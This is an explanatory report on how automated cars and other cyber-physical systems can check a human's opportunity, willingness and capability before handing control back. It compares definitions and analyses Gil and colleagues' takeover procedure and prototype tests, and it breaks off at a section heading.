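# Deciding whether a human is ready to take over an autonomous system: opportunity, willingness and capability

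## Why check on the person before handing over control?

Some autonomous systems can do a job only under certain conditions and must hand control to a person when those conditions end, which is called a takeover. Cars are the most familiar example, but drones and factory robots raise the same problem. Before a takeover, the system can run a readiness check to test whether the person can take on the job at that moment. The opportunity-willingness-capability model is one way to organise this check. It covers whether the person is in the right circumstances to take over, is willing to act and is able to do the task.

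A car that drives itself on motorways may approach a city, where its automation does not work, while the driver is turned round talking to someone in the back seat, with both hands off the wheel. *Designing Human-in-the-Loop Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gil, Albert and colleagues, 2019) uses a car nearing a city as one of its main examples and calls this difficulty the "hand-off" problem. The car can no longer drive itself and needs the driver, who may be texting, reading email or talking, to take control within a short time.

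The city boundary is the edge of the car's operational design domain, the conditions, such as road type and weather, in which its makers designed the automation to work. Before the car gets there, the system issues a takeover request, a signal to the driver to take control. The time budget is the interval between that request and the moment the driver must be in control. If the takeover cannot start, or starts and fails, the system runs a fallback plan. For a car, this usually means reaching a minimal risk condition, which is a stable state, in most cases a stop, that lowers the risk of a crash.

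### What happens if the system only sends a request

The simplest design issues the request and waits for the driver to act. *Learning From Drivers* (Mostafavi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists what the driver must then do within the time budget: drop the other activity, turn back to the road, rebuild an understanding of the traffic, and steer or brake correctly. The first three steps are preparation, and an unready driver has to fit them into the same few seconds, which leaves less time to steer or brake.

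An international standard on driver state puts this as a subtraction, which Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, set out in their review of the field's vocabulary. Takeover time runs from the request to the driver's first significant steering or braking input. Intervention time is what the driver then needs to deal with the situation on the road. Whatever is left over is the margin:

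remaining action time = time budget − (takeover time + intervention time)

Suppose three drivers receive the same takeover request, with a budget of ten seconds for a manoeuvre that takes three. A driver who is already watching the road and responds in two seconds has five to spare. A driver who needs six seconds to turn round, find the wheel and make sense of the traffic has one. A driver who has moved to the passenger seat probably has none. These numbers are invented, and measured takeover times vary a great deal.

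In an influential 2013 scheme by Gold and colleagues, which Maggi and colleagues trace through the later literature, the time allowed for the takeover ends when the automation reaches its limit and switches off. If the driver has done nothing by then, nobody is driving, which is worse than a thin margin. Later versions avoid this by having the automation switch off when the driver first intervenes, but they create a smaller risk. An SAE document on human factors counts hands on the wheel or feet on the pedals as the start of the driver's response, and leaves out where the driver is looking. A system that released control on that evidence alone could release it to a person who had grabbed the wheel while still facing the back seat.

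Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, stress that driving cannot be paused while control changes hands. A car at motorway speed has to be under somebody's control throughout. By contrast, a factory machine can often be stopped until its operator is ready, and operators can halt and restart some sequential control-room tasks during a handover with little harm to the work as a whole.

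A readiness check lets the system match its prompt to the problem. In the design by Gil and colleagues, a driver who is looking away gets a request to pay attention and a person in the wrong seat gets a request to move, while a driver who is already alert does not get a loud warning. The check can also show early that no suitable person is available, so the system can start its fallback plan while most of the time budget remains, rather than when it runs out.

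However, a check that starts only when the time budget for the takeover starts will use up some of that budget. A faulty check could also withhold control from a driver who is able to take it. The value of checking therefore depends largely on how early the system does it and on what the automation can do if the driver is not ready.

### What each level of automation asks of the human

SAE International, an association of engineers, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full automation). ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives technically equivalent definitions. Three of the levels matter here, and they are easiest to tell apart by what the human does.

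| Level | What the automation does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road and supervise constantly |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its operational design domain | Stay ready to respond to a takeover request |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its operational design domain, and its own fallback | Neither |

The hand-off problem becomes serious at Level 3, where the driver is allowed to stop watching the road but is still the fallback when the system reaches its limits. Mostafavi and colleagues name Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot and Honda's Traffic Jam Pilot as commercial examples. The SAE table of roles, which the law firm Simmons & Simmons reproduces in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, describes the Level 3 user as "receptive to a request to intervene" and as responding in a timely manner.

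ISO/SAE explicitly base the levels of driving automation on the role each party is expected to play, regardless of what that party actually does. Their example is a driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the car ahead. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The same must hold at Level 3. Calling a car Level 3 assumes that the person behind the wheel is receptive, but does not ensure it. A readiness check tests that assumption on a particular road at a particular moment.

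The level of automation also affects how much depends on the person being ready to take over. A Level 4 system must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. ISO/SAE give the example of a driverless car in a city centre that suffers a failure, turns on its hazard lights, parks on the road shoulder and summons assistance. The manufacturer may even prevent the occupant from taking over, to reduce the risk of a crash. A Level 3 system is not guaranteed to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. It can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after asking the user to take over, and some Level 3 features can pull onto a clear shoulder by themselves, but there may be no shoulder to use. If the user never responds, a separate vehicle function may bring the car to a controlled stop in its path, possibly in a lane with moving traffic. ISO/SAE call this a failure mitigation strategy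 and distinguish it from reaching a minimal risk condition.

Gil and colleagues' design is for a Level 3 car. If a takeover has not succeeded within ten seconds, their fallback plan is "Drive the car to a minimal risk condition". By the ISO/SAE definitions, however, a Level 3 car can do this only on some stretches of road. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) also calls the minimal risk condition ambiguous. Learning early that the driver is not ready is much more useful where the fallback is a stop in traffic than where the car can park itself.

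Whether a person is ready also depends on how much automation remains after the handover. Merat and Louw imagine a car that works at Level 4 in a few areas and at Level 2 in most. If it passes from a Level 4 area to a Level 2 area, the human has to start supervising. If it passes from a Level 4 area to one with no automation, the human has to steer, control the speed and look out for obstacles, all at once. A person might be ready for the first change but not the second.

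### Planned, emergency and human-initiated takeovers

Gil and colleagues classify takeovers by who starts them and how urgent they are. In a planned takeover, such as that of the car nearing the city, the system starts the transfer and the limit is visible well ahead. In an emergency takeover, such as one caused by a sensor failure, the system has to put the car in a safe situation while transferring control. In the third kind, the human starts the transfer, for instance by turning the steering wheel on seeing a danger. Other classifications are similar. *A taxonomy of autonomous vehicle handover situations* distinguishes scheduled, emergency and non-emergency handovers, and also separates those started by the system from those started by the driver. *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* distinguishes imminent, scheduled and user-initiated ones.

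The type of takeover matters because a check takes time. A planned takeover leaves time to test the driver's state, prompt the driver and test again, but an emergency leaves little. Morgan, Alford and Parkhurst (2016), in *Handover Issues in Autonomous Driving*, a review for a British driverless-car project, expect unplanned transfers to happen "in a context of crisis". In a crisis, a check is useful mainly if the system already has a recent result. Regular timing does not make a takeover easy either. Morgan and colleagues cite a 2014 simulator study in which drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, whether they regained control at regular or irregular intervals.

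A driver who starts the takeover clearly wants to drive, but perhaps should not. Merat and Louw ask, but do not answer, whether a properly working system should give control to an impaired driver who requests it. It is hard to see how sensors could settle the question. Refusing protects other people from a drunk or exhausted driver. But a driver who seizes the wheel may have seen something the automation missed, and stopping to check could block the action that would have prevented a crash. Merat and Louw also describe the opposite danger, in which a driver takes over the steering unnecessarily, disturbs a safe path and causes a collision.

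### Handover or takeover?

Researchers use "handover" for transfers of control in opposite directions. Gil and colleagues use "takeover" when control passes from the system to the driver and "handover" when it passes from the driver to the system. Morgan and colleagues use "handover" for the whole staged period in which the vehicle passes control to the driver, and "takeover" for the point at which the driver has regained it. *Takeover* (2025), an entry in FAME's EU-funded glossary, treats the two words as synonyms for a transfer in either direction.

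Maggi and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers and identified 73 as the root of the inconsistencies. They propose treating handover and takeover as two simultaneous processes in every transfer, with one party handing over control while the other takes it. They also define an "initiator", who requests the transfer, and a "receiver", who gets the request. This is the most logical of the schemes because it separates the direction of the transfer from who requested it, but it is cumbersome when nearly all the discussion concerns one direction.

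From here on, "takeover" means the transfer of control from the system to the human, even where the source uses "handover". The signal that starts it is a "takeover request", which is called a "request to intervene" in SAE documents and a "transition demand" in UN vehicle rules.

### Checking all the time, or only when it matters

A system can monitor the person's state throughout the journey or check it only when a takeover comes up. Gil and colleagues do both, for different tasks. While their car is driving itself under supervision, the driver must be in the driver's seat, attentive and holding the wheel, and a five-second lapse triggers the fallback plan. For the planned takeover near the city, the system checks the takeover conditions when the takeover is needed.

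They place both tasks at Level 3, but in ISO/SAE terms a driver who must stay attentive throughout is supervising, which is Level 2. The distinction matters in practice because a continuous check enforces a duty that a Level 2 driver has at every moment. A Level 3 driver may look away, so a warning each time would remove the freedom that Level 3 is supposed to offer.

The case for checking drivers continuously is strongest when the automation can fail without issuing a takeover request. Merat and Louw describe a driving-simulator experiment on "silent" failures, in which the automation stopped working without warning. In one drive, participants kept their attention on the road by reading words on roadside message signs. In another, the same participants also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift, which made them look down and away from the road. After the failure, they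 left their lane significantly more often, took control more slowly and had more erratic eye movements in the drive with the extra task. The experiment did not test a readiness check, but a check that runs only before a takeover request would not have helped these drivers, because there was no request.

At Level 3, checking on demand may also reveal that the driver is asleep or out of the driver's seat when there is least time to respond. A reasonable compromise is to decide when to check for each problem by how long it takes to fix. A driver can look up or take hold of the wheel fairly quickly, so the system can leave those checks until a takeover is near. Waking up or changing seats takes longer, so the system needs to monitor continuously whether the driver is awake and in the driver's seat.

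## What do opportunity, willingness and capability mean?

The opportunity-willingness-capability model comes from computer security research, where it described computer users rather than drivers. Eskins and Sanders (2011) introduced it in *The multiple-asymmetric-utility system model* because analysts lacked a good way to include people when they estimated how secure a system was. Users can create or close security holes, and the way a system works affects what they do. Yet some methods left users out, and others assumed that users behaved the same way whatever the system was like.

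Eskins and Sanders call a system of this kind a "cyber-human system". They sort its parts into opportunity, willingness and capability, according to how each part affects a task. For example, a user may be unable to install a security update because they have no network connection, which is a matter of opportunity, or because they lack the skill, which is a matter of capability.

### Decisions that affect the whole system

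Eskins and Sanders also represented human decisions explicitly in the model, using an element they call the human decision point. They did this because security models usually represented the behaviour of attackers but not of ordinary users, according to a project page from the University of Illinois, where Sanders's group worked.

*Quantitative Security Evaluation with Human in the Loop* (Noureddine, Keefe and colleagues, 2015), a set of slides that Sanders co-wrote, describes a human decision point as a special kind of task in which a person makes a decision that typically affects the security of the whole system. The example given is a computer whose anti-virus signatures, the files that let it recognise known viruses, are out of date. If the user decides to update them, the system moves to a safer state; otherwise it stays as it was.

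In the model, willingness is the probability that the user chooses to do the task. The slides list five influences on it: workload, cognitive load, frustration with the security policy, satisfaction with the policy, and the presence of sanctions. *Human-aware Science of Security* (Bashir, Keefe and colleagues, 2015), an earlier presentation from the same group, states the underlying assumption that people tend to maximise "local" utility, meaning roughly what is best for them in their own situation. If an engineer with a deadline stops to install an update, she alone loses the time, while most of the benefit goes to her firm. She may well skip it, even with a working connection and the skill to do it.

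A driver who receives a takeover request is at much the same kind of human decision point. A driver halfway through a film has to stop watching to take over, while ignoring the request endangers other road users as well as the driver.

Eskins's doctoral dissertation, *Modeling human decision points in complex systems* (2013), set out a formal modelling language called the Human-Influenced Task-Oriented Process (HITOP). In HITOP, a process is a set of tasks, and in each task a participant does something using a component of the system. The language defines the system's possible states and the rules for moving between them, so a computer can run the model. The Illinois group planned to apply it to an engineer who works partly in the office and partly from home over a secure connection, and has to do jobs such as changing a password or updating an operating system.

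CPS-VO's *Data-Driven Model-Based Decision-Making* (2016), a progress report on the project, describes HITOP as evaluating opportunity, willingness and capability for individual tasks. This means a person's willingness and capability can differ from task to task. The engineer may be able to change a password but not to repair a failed update, and a driver may be ready to supervise a car but not to steer it.

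Noureddine and colleagues wanted to find out which of two policies or technologies was riskier, and wrote in their slides that "the actual numbers are not the goal". They also listed unsolved problems, including how to choose the utility functions, where to get the input data and how to validate the model. According to the progress report, the project was still developing its data collection in January 2016. A readiness check has to be right about one driver at one moment, and a model that correctly ranks two password policies for an office could still be wrong about that driver.

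### Three sets of definitions

In the Illinois slides, opportunity means the prerequisites for doing a task, such as network access or a physical workstation. Willingness is the decision to do the task. Capability is the participant's ability to do it, which includes knowledge, skills and time. According to the slides, willingness is always present in non-human participants. A backup program with a connection and the right code will run, but a person with everything necessary may decide not to do the task.

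*Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cámara, Moreno and Garlan, 2015) adapts the model for software that changes its own configuration when conditions change. Its example is a system that collects data from sensors at renewable-energy plants. When the system needs more processing power, it can activate a spare computer or text an operator to set one up by hand. The operator is slower but usually gets more out of the equipment, so the system has to assess whether a suitable operator is available and likely to succeed.

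For Cámara and colleagues, opportunity is whether the operator can take the job, which depends on whether they are on site and whether they are busy. Willingness covers temporary factors that affect the operator's disposition, such as load, stamina and stress. Capability is the likelihood that the operator will do the job successfully, which depends on fixed attributes such as training.

Gil and colleagues applied the model to cars. They define opportunity as the conditions that must hold before a person can attempt a task, such as being in the driver's seat and having hands on the wheel. Willingness is the person's predisposition to do the task, which they relate to attention, stress, load, motivation and how busy the person is. Capability, which they call "capacity", covers the skills and abilities needed for success, any devices the person needs, and emotional states that might reduce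 the person's ability.

The definitions agree about skill and training, but they differ about several things that can change during a journey or a shift.

| Factor | Noureddine and colleagues | Cámara and colleagues | Gil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill and training | Capability | Capability | Capability |
| Workload | Willingness | Willingness | Willingness |
| Being busy | Not classified | Opportunity | Willingness |
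| Emotional state | Willingness (frustration) | Not classified, but capability is fixed | Capability |
| Equipment | Opportunity | Not classified | Capability |
| Attention | Not classified | Willingness, by implication | Willingness |

### Do the disagreements matter?

The disagreement about being busy is partly about what the word means. In the model that Cámara and colleagues built, an operator becomes busy when the system assigns a job and stops being busy when the job ends. Gil and colleagues mean something closer to how much of the person's attention is already in use. An operator waiting for a slow machine to restart is busy in the first sense, despite having attention to spare. A driver in the middle of an argument is busy only in the second sense, with little attention left but no assigned job.

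Even so, Gil and colleagues do not fully separate opportunity from willingness. They put the activity a person is carrying out under opportunity and how busy the person is under willingness, so a driver writing a text message could fail either condition, or both.

Whether "busy" counts under opportunity or willingness makes no difference to a check that requires every condition to hold, because the takeover has to wait either way. It does matter in the energy example, where opportunity determines whether the system can give the operator the job, while willingness and capability only change the odds of success. If Cámara and colleagues counted "busy" under willingness instead, their system could send a new job to an operator who was in the middle of another one.

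If capability is fixed, a system can record it once, perhaps before the journey starts, but the system has to keep checking anything that varies. Treating capability as fixed also leaves no good place for drunkenness, because a drunk driver still has a licence and years of experience, and may be very willing to drive. The broader definition from Gil and colleagues works better here, but it places stress under willingness and emotional states under capability, and the two are hard to tell apart in a frightened driver.

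Dividing capability by how long it lasts is more useful. Training and eyesight change slowly, while alcohol, sleepiness and panic can remove a person's ability for minutes or hours. In the rest of this report, capability includes both kinds.

The Illinois definition seems better for classifying equipment. Gil and colleagues treat owning a smartphone as part of a person's capability, but somebody can lend a phone in seconds, unlike a skill. Putting the phone under opportunity, with the workstation and the network connection, groups together the problems that a change of circumstances can solve.

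### One driver who fails each condition in turn

Gil and colleagues draw opportunity, willingness and capability as overlapping circles and require the person's state to fall where all three overlap. This implies that each condition is necessary and that together they are all that a takeover requires of the person.

Suppose a car is driving itself on a motorway and will reach the limit of its automation in two minutes. Its owner, who has driven for twenty years, is rested, sober and watching the road.

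If she is in the passenger seat, she lacks only opportunity. She wants to drive and knows how, but she cannot reach the pedals, so the takeover cannot start until she moves to the driver's seat.

Now suppose she is in the driver's seat but leaves the car in charge because she thinks it is being overcautious. She lacks only willingness, and again no takeover happens. Her reluctance may not last, though. Willingness, at least as the Illinois group describes it, depends on what the person stands to gain or lose, and the takeover request itself can change that. She might take the wheel as soon as the car starts to slow down, because the alternative is stopping in traffic.

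Finally, suppose she is in the driver's seat and keen to drive, but a migraine has blurred her vision. She lacks only capability. This case is more dangerous than the other two because she can still take the wheel, the automation can switch off, and the car can then drift out of its lane.

Each condition can fail while the other two hold, but the consequences differ. A driver needs both opportunity and willingness to attempt a takeover at all. She can attempt one without capability and might manage on a straight, empty road, but it will probably go badly. The definitions reflect this difference. Gil and colleagues tie opportunity to attempting a task and capability to succeeding at it, and Cámara and colleagues define capability as a likelihood.

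The conditions can fail separately but still be related in practice. The migraine that blurs the driver's vision will probably also make her less willing to drive, and training can make people both better at a task and more willing to do it. The Illinois group's own work points to such a link. In Noureddine, Keefe and colleagues' poster *Quantitative Security Metrics with Human in the Loop*, the utility functions that determine a user's security decisions include training and experience, which count as capability in all three sets of definitions. Such a link is a problem for Cámara and colleagues, who multiply a probability for willingness by a probability for capability. That calculation is valid only if the two vary independently.

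The claim that the three conditions are sufficient is weaker. A driver might meet all of them and still fail because the car requested the takeover too late. The Illinois definition could cover this case by counting time as part of capability, but the time available for a takeover depends mostly on the road and the automation, and it would be strange to call a driver less capable because a sensor failed. Gil and colleagues also require that the radio not be too loud, which is not a condition about the person.

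### Where does attention belong?

Distraction is a harder case for the model because it concerns the driver rather than the surroundings. Suppose the same driver is in her seat, healthy and happy to take over, but looking at her phone. In the everyday sense of the words, she has the opportunity, willingness and capability to drive, but she is not ready to take over.

Gil and colleagues avoid this result by treating attention as part of willingness. They explain that a person without enough attention to spare "will not be able to perform the task". But that is a reason to count attention as part of capability, since it concerns what the person can do rather than what the person is inclined to do. Cámara and colleagues mention attention only briefly, listing it with load among the transient factors that affect human behaviour. The Illinois poster uses different headings. It groups lack of attention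 with stress and fatigue as "cognitive factors", and puts workload and training under the business environment.

One reason to classify attention under willingness is that people partly choose where to look. A driver who keeps returning to her phone after several warnings may not want to drive. This reasoning doesn't apply to a driver who is absorbed in a message and has not noticed the warning.

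The distinction affects what the car should do next. A distracted driver who is willing to drive needs an alert that gets her attention, but a driver who has noticed the request and rejected it needs a reason to change her mind. A louder alert may only annoy her. If the system records both drivers as unwilling, it cannot choose between these responses.

A system can also mistake an unwilling driver for a willing one, because a driver who distrusts the car may watch the road closely without wanting to take over. Attention is the only willingness factor that Gil and colleagues include in the conditions for their planned takeover, so a driver could meet those conditions whether or not she wants to drive. Their design partly makes up for this by asking the driver to confirm before control passes. Her confirmation is better evidence of willingness than where she is looking, but it comes only after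 the takeover process has begun.

Attention does not fit well into any of the three categories, so it is best to test it separately and to use "willingness" only for the person's disposition to do the task.

### A similar model in psychology

COM-B, a better-known model from psychology, uses two of the same three words. In this model, which Susan Michie, Maartje van Stralen and Robert West published in 2011, capability, opportunity and motivation together produce behaviour. It is mainly used to design programmes that change behaviour, such as those that help people stop smoking.

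Motivation in COM-B is broader than willingness, because it includes habits and emotional reactions as well as deliberate decisions. Opportunity covers everything outside the person that makes the behaviour possible or prompts it, including social pressure. In 2012, James Cane, Denise O'Connor and Michie linked COM-B to a more detailed list of influences, placing attention under capability and emotion under motivation. Gil and colleagues instead place attention under willingness and emotion under capability.

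In COM-B, capability and opportunity can each change motivation, and behaviour can change all three. For example, someone who rarely drives by hand may lose skill, become less confident and then be less willing to take over, which reduces practice further. A readiness check that measures only the driver's present state would detect the reluctance but not its cause. The cause hardly matters a minute before a takeover, but it would matter a great deal to a manufacturer trying to keep drivers in practice.

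### Later models of people in cyber-physical systems

Some later researchers have described people in more detail. *A Conceptual Reference Model for Human as a Service Provider in Cyber Physical Systems* (Ignatius and Bahsoon, 2021) is about systems that combine computers with physical machinery and may call on a person for help, much as one program calls on another. To find the right person, the system needs a description of what each person offers. Ignatius and Bahsoon base this description on O*NET, a database of occupations and the characteristics of the people who work in them.

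Their description has three main parts. Characteristics include a person's innate abilities, preferences about when and where to work, and other influences on how reliably the person performs. Qualifications include skills, knowledge, education and experience. Potential is the person's capacity to improve, which has no counterpart in the opportunity-willingness-capability model. Most of these attributes correspond to capability, though preferences are closer to willingness. Location and time belong largely to a separate description of the context.

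The most useful refinement for takeovers is to separate skill from knowledge. Ignatius and Bahsoon point out that a skilled driver who knows one city will find it difficult to drive in another. A car that hands over control at the edge of a city may be giving it to a driver who has never been there. A licence and a long driving record would not show this, but the car's navigation history might.

A description this detailed is useful mainly when the system can choose among several people. A private car usually has one possible driver, and knowing that driver's education or potential to improve does not help with a handover in the next thirty seconds. A control centre with many remote operators could use the information to assign each vehicle to a suitable operator. Ignatius and Bahsoon tested their model against criteria such as completeness, clarity and consistency, and worked through a medical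 example. Those tests can show that the description is well organised, but not that people selected with it do the job better.

Choosing among several people also raises a question of fairness, which does not arise with a single driver. *Self-adaptation in Human-in-the-Loop Cyber-Physical Systems using digital twins* (Ignatius, 2024) adds human values to the reference model and applies three principles of distributive justice to how a system divides tasks. A control centre that always picked the operator who seemed most ready would give its best operators the most work, and the extra work could eventually make them less willing and less able to take over.

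## How does the check run before a takeover?

To turn the three conditions into something a car can run, Gil and colleagues divide driving into tasks that the car and the driver share. Each task has a starting event and a fallback plan in case it fails. It can also have a time limit and a precondition that must hold before its main actions begin. The two tasks they work out in full are the planned takeover of a car nearing a city and supervised autonomous driving, in which the driver monitors the car as it drives itself.

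### What the car tests

The takeover task begins when the car detects that it is about to leave its operational design domain. The car looks for a person with the "driver profile", meaning somebody who has a driving licence. It then tests whether this statement is true:

in the driver's seat AND attention high AND hands on the wheel AND radio not loud

The takeover goes ahead only if all four conditions are true at the same time. An alert driver with both hands on the wheel still fails the check if the music is too loud.

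The precondition contains two opportunity conditions (the driver's seat and the hands) and one willingness condition (attention). The radio is part of the surroundings, and *Engineering Human-in-the-Loop Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2020 follow-up by Gil, Albert and colleagues, also lists it under opportunity. Capability enters only through the driver profile, not the precondition. The framework would allow a fuller test. Its examples include low stress as a willingness condition and a high level of experience as a capability condition, but the takeover task uses neither.

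If part of the precondition fails, the car tries to correct it. But capability is part of the driver profile, and if nobody in the car has that profile, the car goes straight to its fallback plan. This makes sense for a licence, which nobody can obtain in the next few seconds.

The check works less well for a drunk licence holder. She passes the profile test, and she may also pass the precondition by staring at the road with both hands on the wheel. A designer who had a way to detect drunkenness could add sobriety to the profile, so that the car would go directly to the fallback plan. Adding it to the precondition would waste time, because prompting her can't make her sober.

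### From the first test to the transfer

When a condition fails, the car runs a preparatory action, which is something it does to make that condition true. The whole procedure goes as follows:

1. The car monitors its surroundings and detects that it needs a driver.
2. It looks for a person with the driver profile. If it finds nobody, it starts the fallback plan.
3. It tests the four parts of the precondition.
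4. It runs a preparatory action for each part that fails, then tests again.
5. Once all four parts hold, it notifies the driver that he or she must take over.
6. The driver confirms by using the steering wheel or the brake pedal.
7. The car transfers control, then gives feedback about the new driving mode.

The car has four preparatory actions, one for each part of the precondition. It can turn down the radio itself. It can also ask the driver to move to the driver's seat, pay attention or take the wheel, but it then has to wait to see whether the driver complies.

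The driver's hands must already be on the wheel, so the confirmation requires more than touching it. Gil and colleagues' prototype therefore checks for pressure on the wheel or the pedal.

The car keeps testing the precondition after notifying the driver. If she lets go of the wheel before the takeover is complete, the car prompts her to hold it again. Meanwhile, a ten-second timer runs. If it runs out before the driver has control, the car cancels the takeover and starts its fallback plan of driving to a minimal risk condition. The timer covers both a driver who never becomes ready and one who is ready but never confirms.

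In this framework a fallback plan is itself a task, and some fallback plans may call on a human. The plan for a failed takeover should not depend on the human, because the car has just detected that the human is not responding.

### Two drivers and ten seconds

Suppose two drivers in identical cars are each approaching a city. Both are in the driver's seat, reading their phones with their hands off the wheel and the radio loud. The ten-second limit comes from Gil and colleagues, and the other times are invented.

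| Time | Driver who becomes ready | Driver who does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Three of the four conditions fail. The car asks her to pay attention and take the wheel, and turns down the radio. | Three of the four conditions fail. The car asks him to pay attention and take the wheel, and turns down the radio. |
| 2 seconds | She puts down her phone and looks at the road. | He puts one hand on the wheel and goes on reading. |
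| 4 seconds | She takes the wheel. All four conditions now hold, so the car notifies her that she must take over. | Attention still fails, so the car asks for it again. |
| 6 seconds | She presses the brake pedal to confirm. The car transfers control and beeps. | He goes on reading. |
| 10 seconds | She has been driving for four seconds. | The time runs out. The car cancels the takeover and starts the fallback plan. |

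The car notifies a driver to take over only when all four conditions hold, so the second driver never gets that notification. He hears only requests to pay attention and take hold of the wheel, and the car gives identical prompts during supervised autonomous driving. A driver who hears them often might well ignore them, not knowing that this time the car is about to stop driving.

In the 2020 follow-up, Gil and colleagues let the car run preparatory actions at any point in the takeover, so the notification no longer has to wait for them. However, they also set no order between the preparatory actions and the transfer of control, so a developer would have to add a rule that stops the car from transferring control while it is still prompting the driver to look up. A better design would notify the driver at once, with the reason, and delay only the transfer until the precondition is met.

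### When the ten seconds start

Gil and colleagues describe the time limit in two ways. In one passage, the driver has ten seconds from the notification. In their account of the prototype, the timer runs throughout the procedure, including the preparatory actions.

The limit works only if the timer starts when the task starts. The car never notifies the driver who keeps reading, so a timer that started at the notification would never start for him. The car would keep prompting him to look up and would reach the city without starting its fallback plan.

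Starting the timer with the task leaves a driver who is slow to get ready little time to confirm. If the first driver had needed nine seconds to put down her phone and take the wheel, she would have had one second to hear the notification, understand it and press the brake. The request to change seats is even harder to satisfy, because hardly anyone could climb from the passenger seat into the driver's seat of a moving car, take the wheel and confirm within ten seconds. Trying might also be dangerous.

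Gil and colleagues do not explain why they chose ten seconds, and a planned takeover should rarely need such a tight limit. The car can detect the city boundary in advance, perhaps minutes ahead. But when the timer runs out, their procedure goes straight to the fallback plan, even if there is plenty of road left. If the car began the procedure two minutes before the boundary, it could make several attempts before using the fallback plan.

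### How much each prompt should intrude

Gil and colleagues give each action a level of obtrusiveness, because a car that made every message prominent would soon annoy its driver. The level depends on who starts the action and how much of the driver's attention it demands. A high-attention message requires the driver to be fully aware of it, a slight-attention message demands less, and a low-attention message may take some effort to notice.

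| Action | Who acts | Attention | Method in the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the driver to move, look up or take the wheel | Car | High | Speech, with text and an icon on the dashboard |
| Turn down the radio | Car | Low | Text on the dashboard |
| Notify the driver of the takeover | Car | High | Speech, with text and an icon on the dashboard |
| Confirm the takeover | Driver | Slight | Pressure on the steering wheel or brake pedal |
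| Transfer control | Car | Low | Text on the dashboard |
| Give the new driving mode | Car | Slight | Beep, with text on the dashboard |

The weakest choice in the table is the one for the transfer of control. At that moment the driver becomes responsible for the car, but the only sign is a line of text on the dashboard. A driver who is looking at the road, as the precondition requires, will probably not read it. She is more likely to notice the beep that follows, which Gil and colleagues added late, after they realised while checking the tasks that the takeover needed a feedback action after the transfer. They had the same problem in the follow-up, where participants at first rated most of the tasks poorly for understandability, and they again remedied it by telling people which driving mode the car had ended up in.

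In the follow-up, Gil and colleagues have the designer first decide how much attention an action should demand, then pick a type of signal that suits that level, such as speech, a beep or vibration, and finally choose a device that can produce it. Because the device is chosen last, the same takeover design could use a vibrating seat in one car and a phone message in another system.

This scheme determines how the car should prompt the driver, on the assumption that it should send a prompt at all. Li, Cámara and colleagues (2021), in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems*, treat whether to send a notice as a separate decision. Advance notice can help an operator concentrate on a task and understand its context before starting. But the operator may ignore the notice, and its value also depends on factors such as the operator's training. They use probabilities to work out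 when to send a notice and in what form, and illustrate the method with an example in which people and robots deliver goods together.

With ten seconds left, a fixed rule that sends a prompt for every failed condition is probably good enough. The more important difference is that the prompts in the takeover task ask the driver to look at the road and hold the wheel, whereas Li and colleagues are concerned with whether the person understands the task. A message such as "city ahead, roundabout in 300 metres" would give a driver more information than a request to pay attention.

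### The prototype

Gil and colleagues built a small car simulator from inexpensive electronics to find out whether the design would run. An Arduino Mega 2560, a simple controller board, reads most of the sensors and operates the devices. It connects to a Raspberry Pi 3, a single-board computer that runs the takeover procedure and a web page that imitates a dashboard.

The prototype senses each part of the precondition separately. People wear RFID tags (small radio labels), and readers in the driver's and passenger seats detect who is sitting in each. A contact sensor detects hands on the wheel, a small camera follows the driver's eyes, and a sound sensor measures the noise in the car. Production cars use other methods for some of this. The prototype implemented automated driving only in outline, because Gil and colleagues wanted to test how the car and the driver worked together rather than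 how well the car drove.

The RFID tags identify both the driver profile and the seat. If a licensed driver is in the passenger seat, the prototype detects her profile there and asks her to move. If she is in the back, no reader can detect her tag, so the prototype should find no driver and start the fallback plan, even though someone in the car could drive. The tags also cannot show whether somebody has put on the wrong one.

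### What the 28 tests covered

Gil and colleagues tested seven tasks. Two were supervised driving, with either the car or the human in control. Two transferred control from the driver to the car, and three did the reverse. For each task, they varied whether the driver did what the car asked and whether conditions were favourable at the start. This gave four test cases per task and 28 in total.

A person played the driver and followed instructions about how to start and whether to react. In one test of supervised autonomous driving, the driver began with her hands off the wheel, facing away from the road, and asked the car to drive itself. The car prompted her to take the wheel and pay attention. She did both, and the car displayed a message that it was in autonomous mode.

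For each case, Gil and colleagues wrote down the expected results and compared them with what the prototype did. They checked whether the task reached its goal or the fallback plan, whether the car gave the specified feedback, and whether each message used the right level of attention. They report that the results matched.

The detailed published cases cover supervised autonomous driving, where an uncooperative driver causes no trouble if conditions are already favourable, because the car doesn't need her to do anything. In a takeover, such a driver would be in the driver's seat, watching the road and holding the wheel, but would never confirm the takeover. According to the specification, the car should then wait until the ten seconds run out and start the fallback plan. Of the four cases, this is the only one in which a driver meets the whole precondition and still refuses to drive.

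Gil and colleagues tested whether the prototype "behaves as defined in its specification". A prototype can do that and still be unsafe. If the specification had allowed two seconds for a takeover, a prototype that ended the attempt after two seconds would have passed. The driver's reactions were scripted, so the tests couldn't measure how often a real driver would respond. The tests also didn't measure how well anyone steered after taking control.

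In a follow-up slightly closer to real use, Gil and colleagues invited six friends and relatives to try a laboratory mock-up with a steering wheel, a brake pedal and driving sounds. They encouraged the participants to use their phones between tasks. An operator set the driver's state on a web page and triggered the car's actions by hand.

On average, the participants responded in 1.3 seconds in the planned takeover and 1.15 seconds in the emergency one. Gil and colleagues accepted times up to 1.42 seconds, twice the average reaction time in a study they used for reference. They rated the design lower on getting the driver's attention than on their other three aims, and suggested that people respond more slowly when they know they are in an experiment.

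These times show how quickly people reacted to a prompt when they had no traffic to deal with. Regaining control of a moving car is much harder. The operator also entered the driver's state by hand, so the experiment did not test whether sensors could judge it correctly.

### Contradictions in the design

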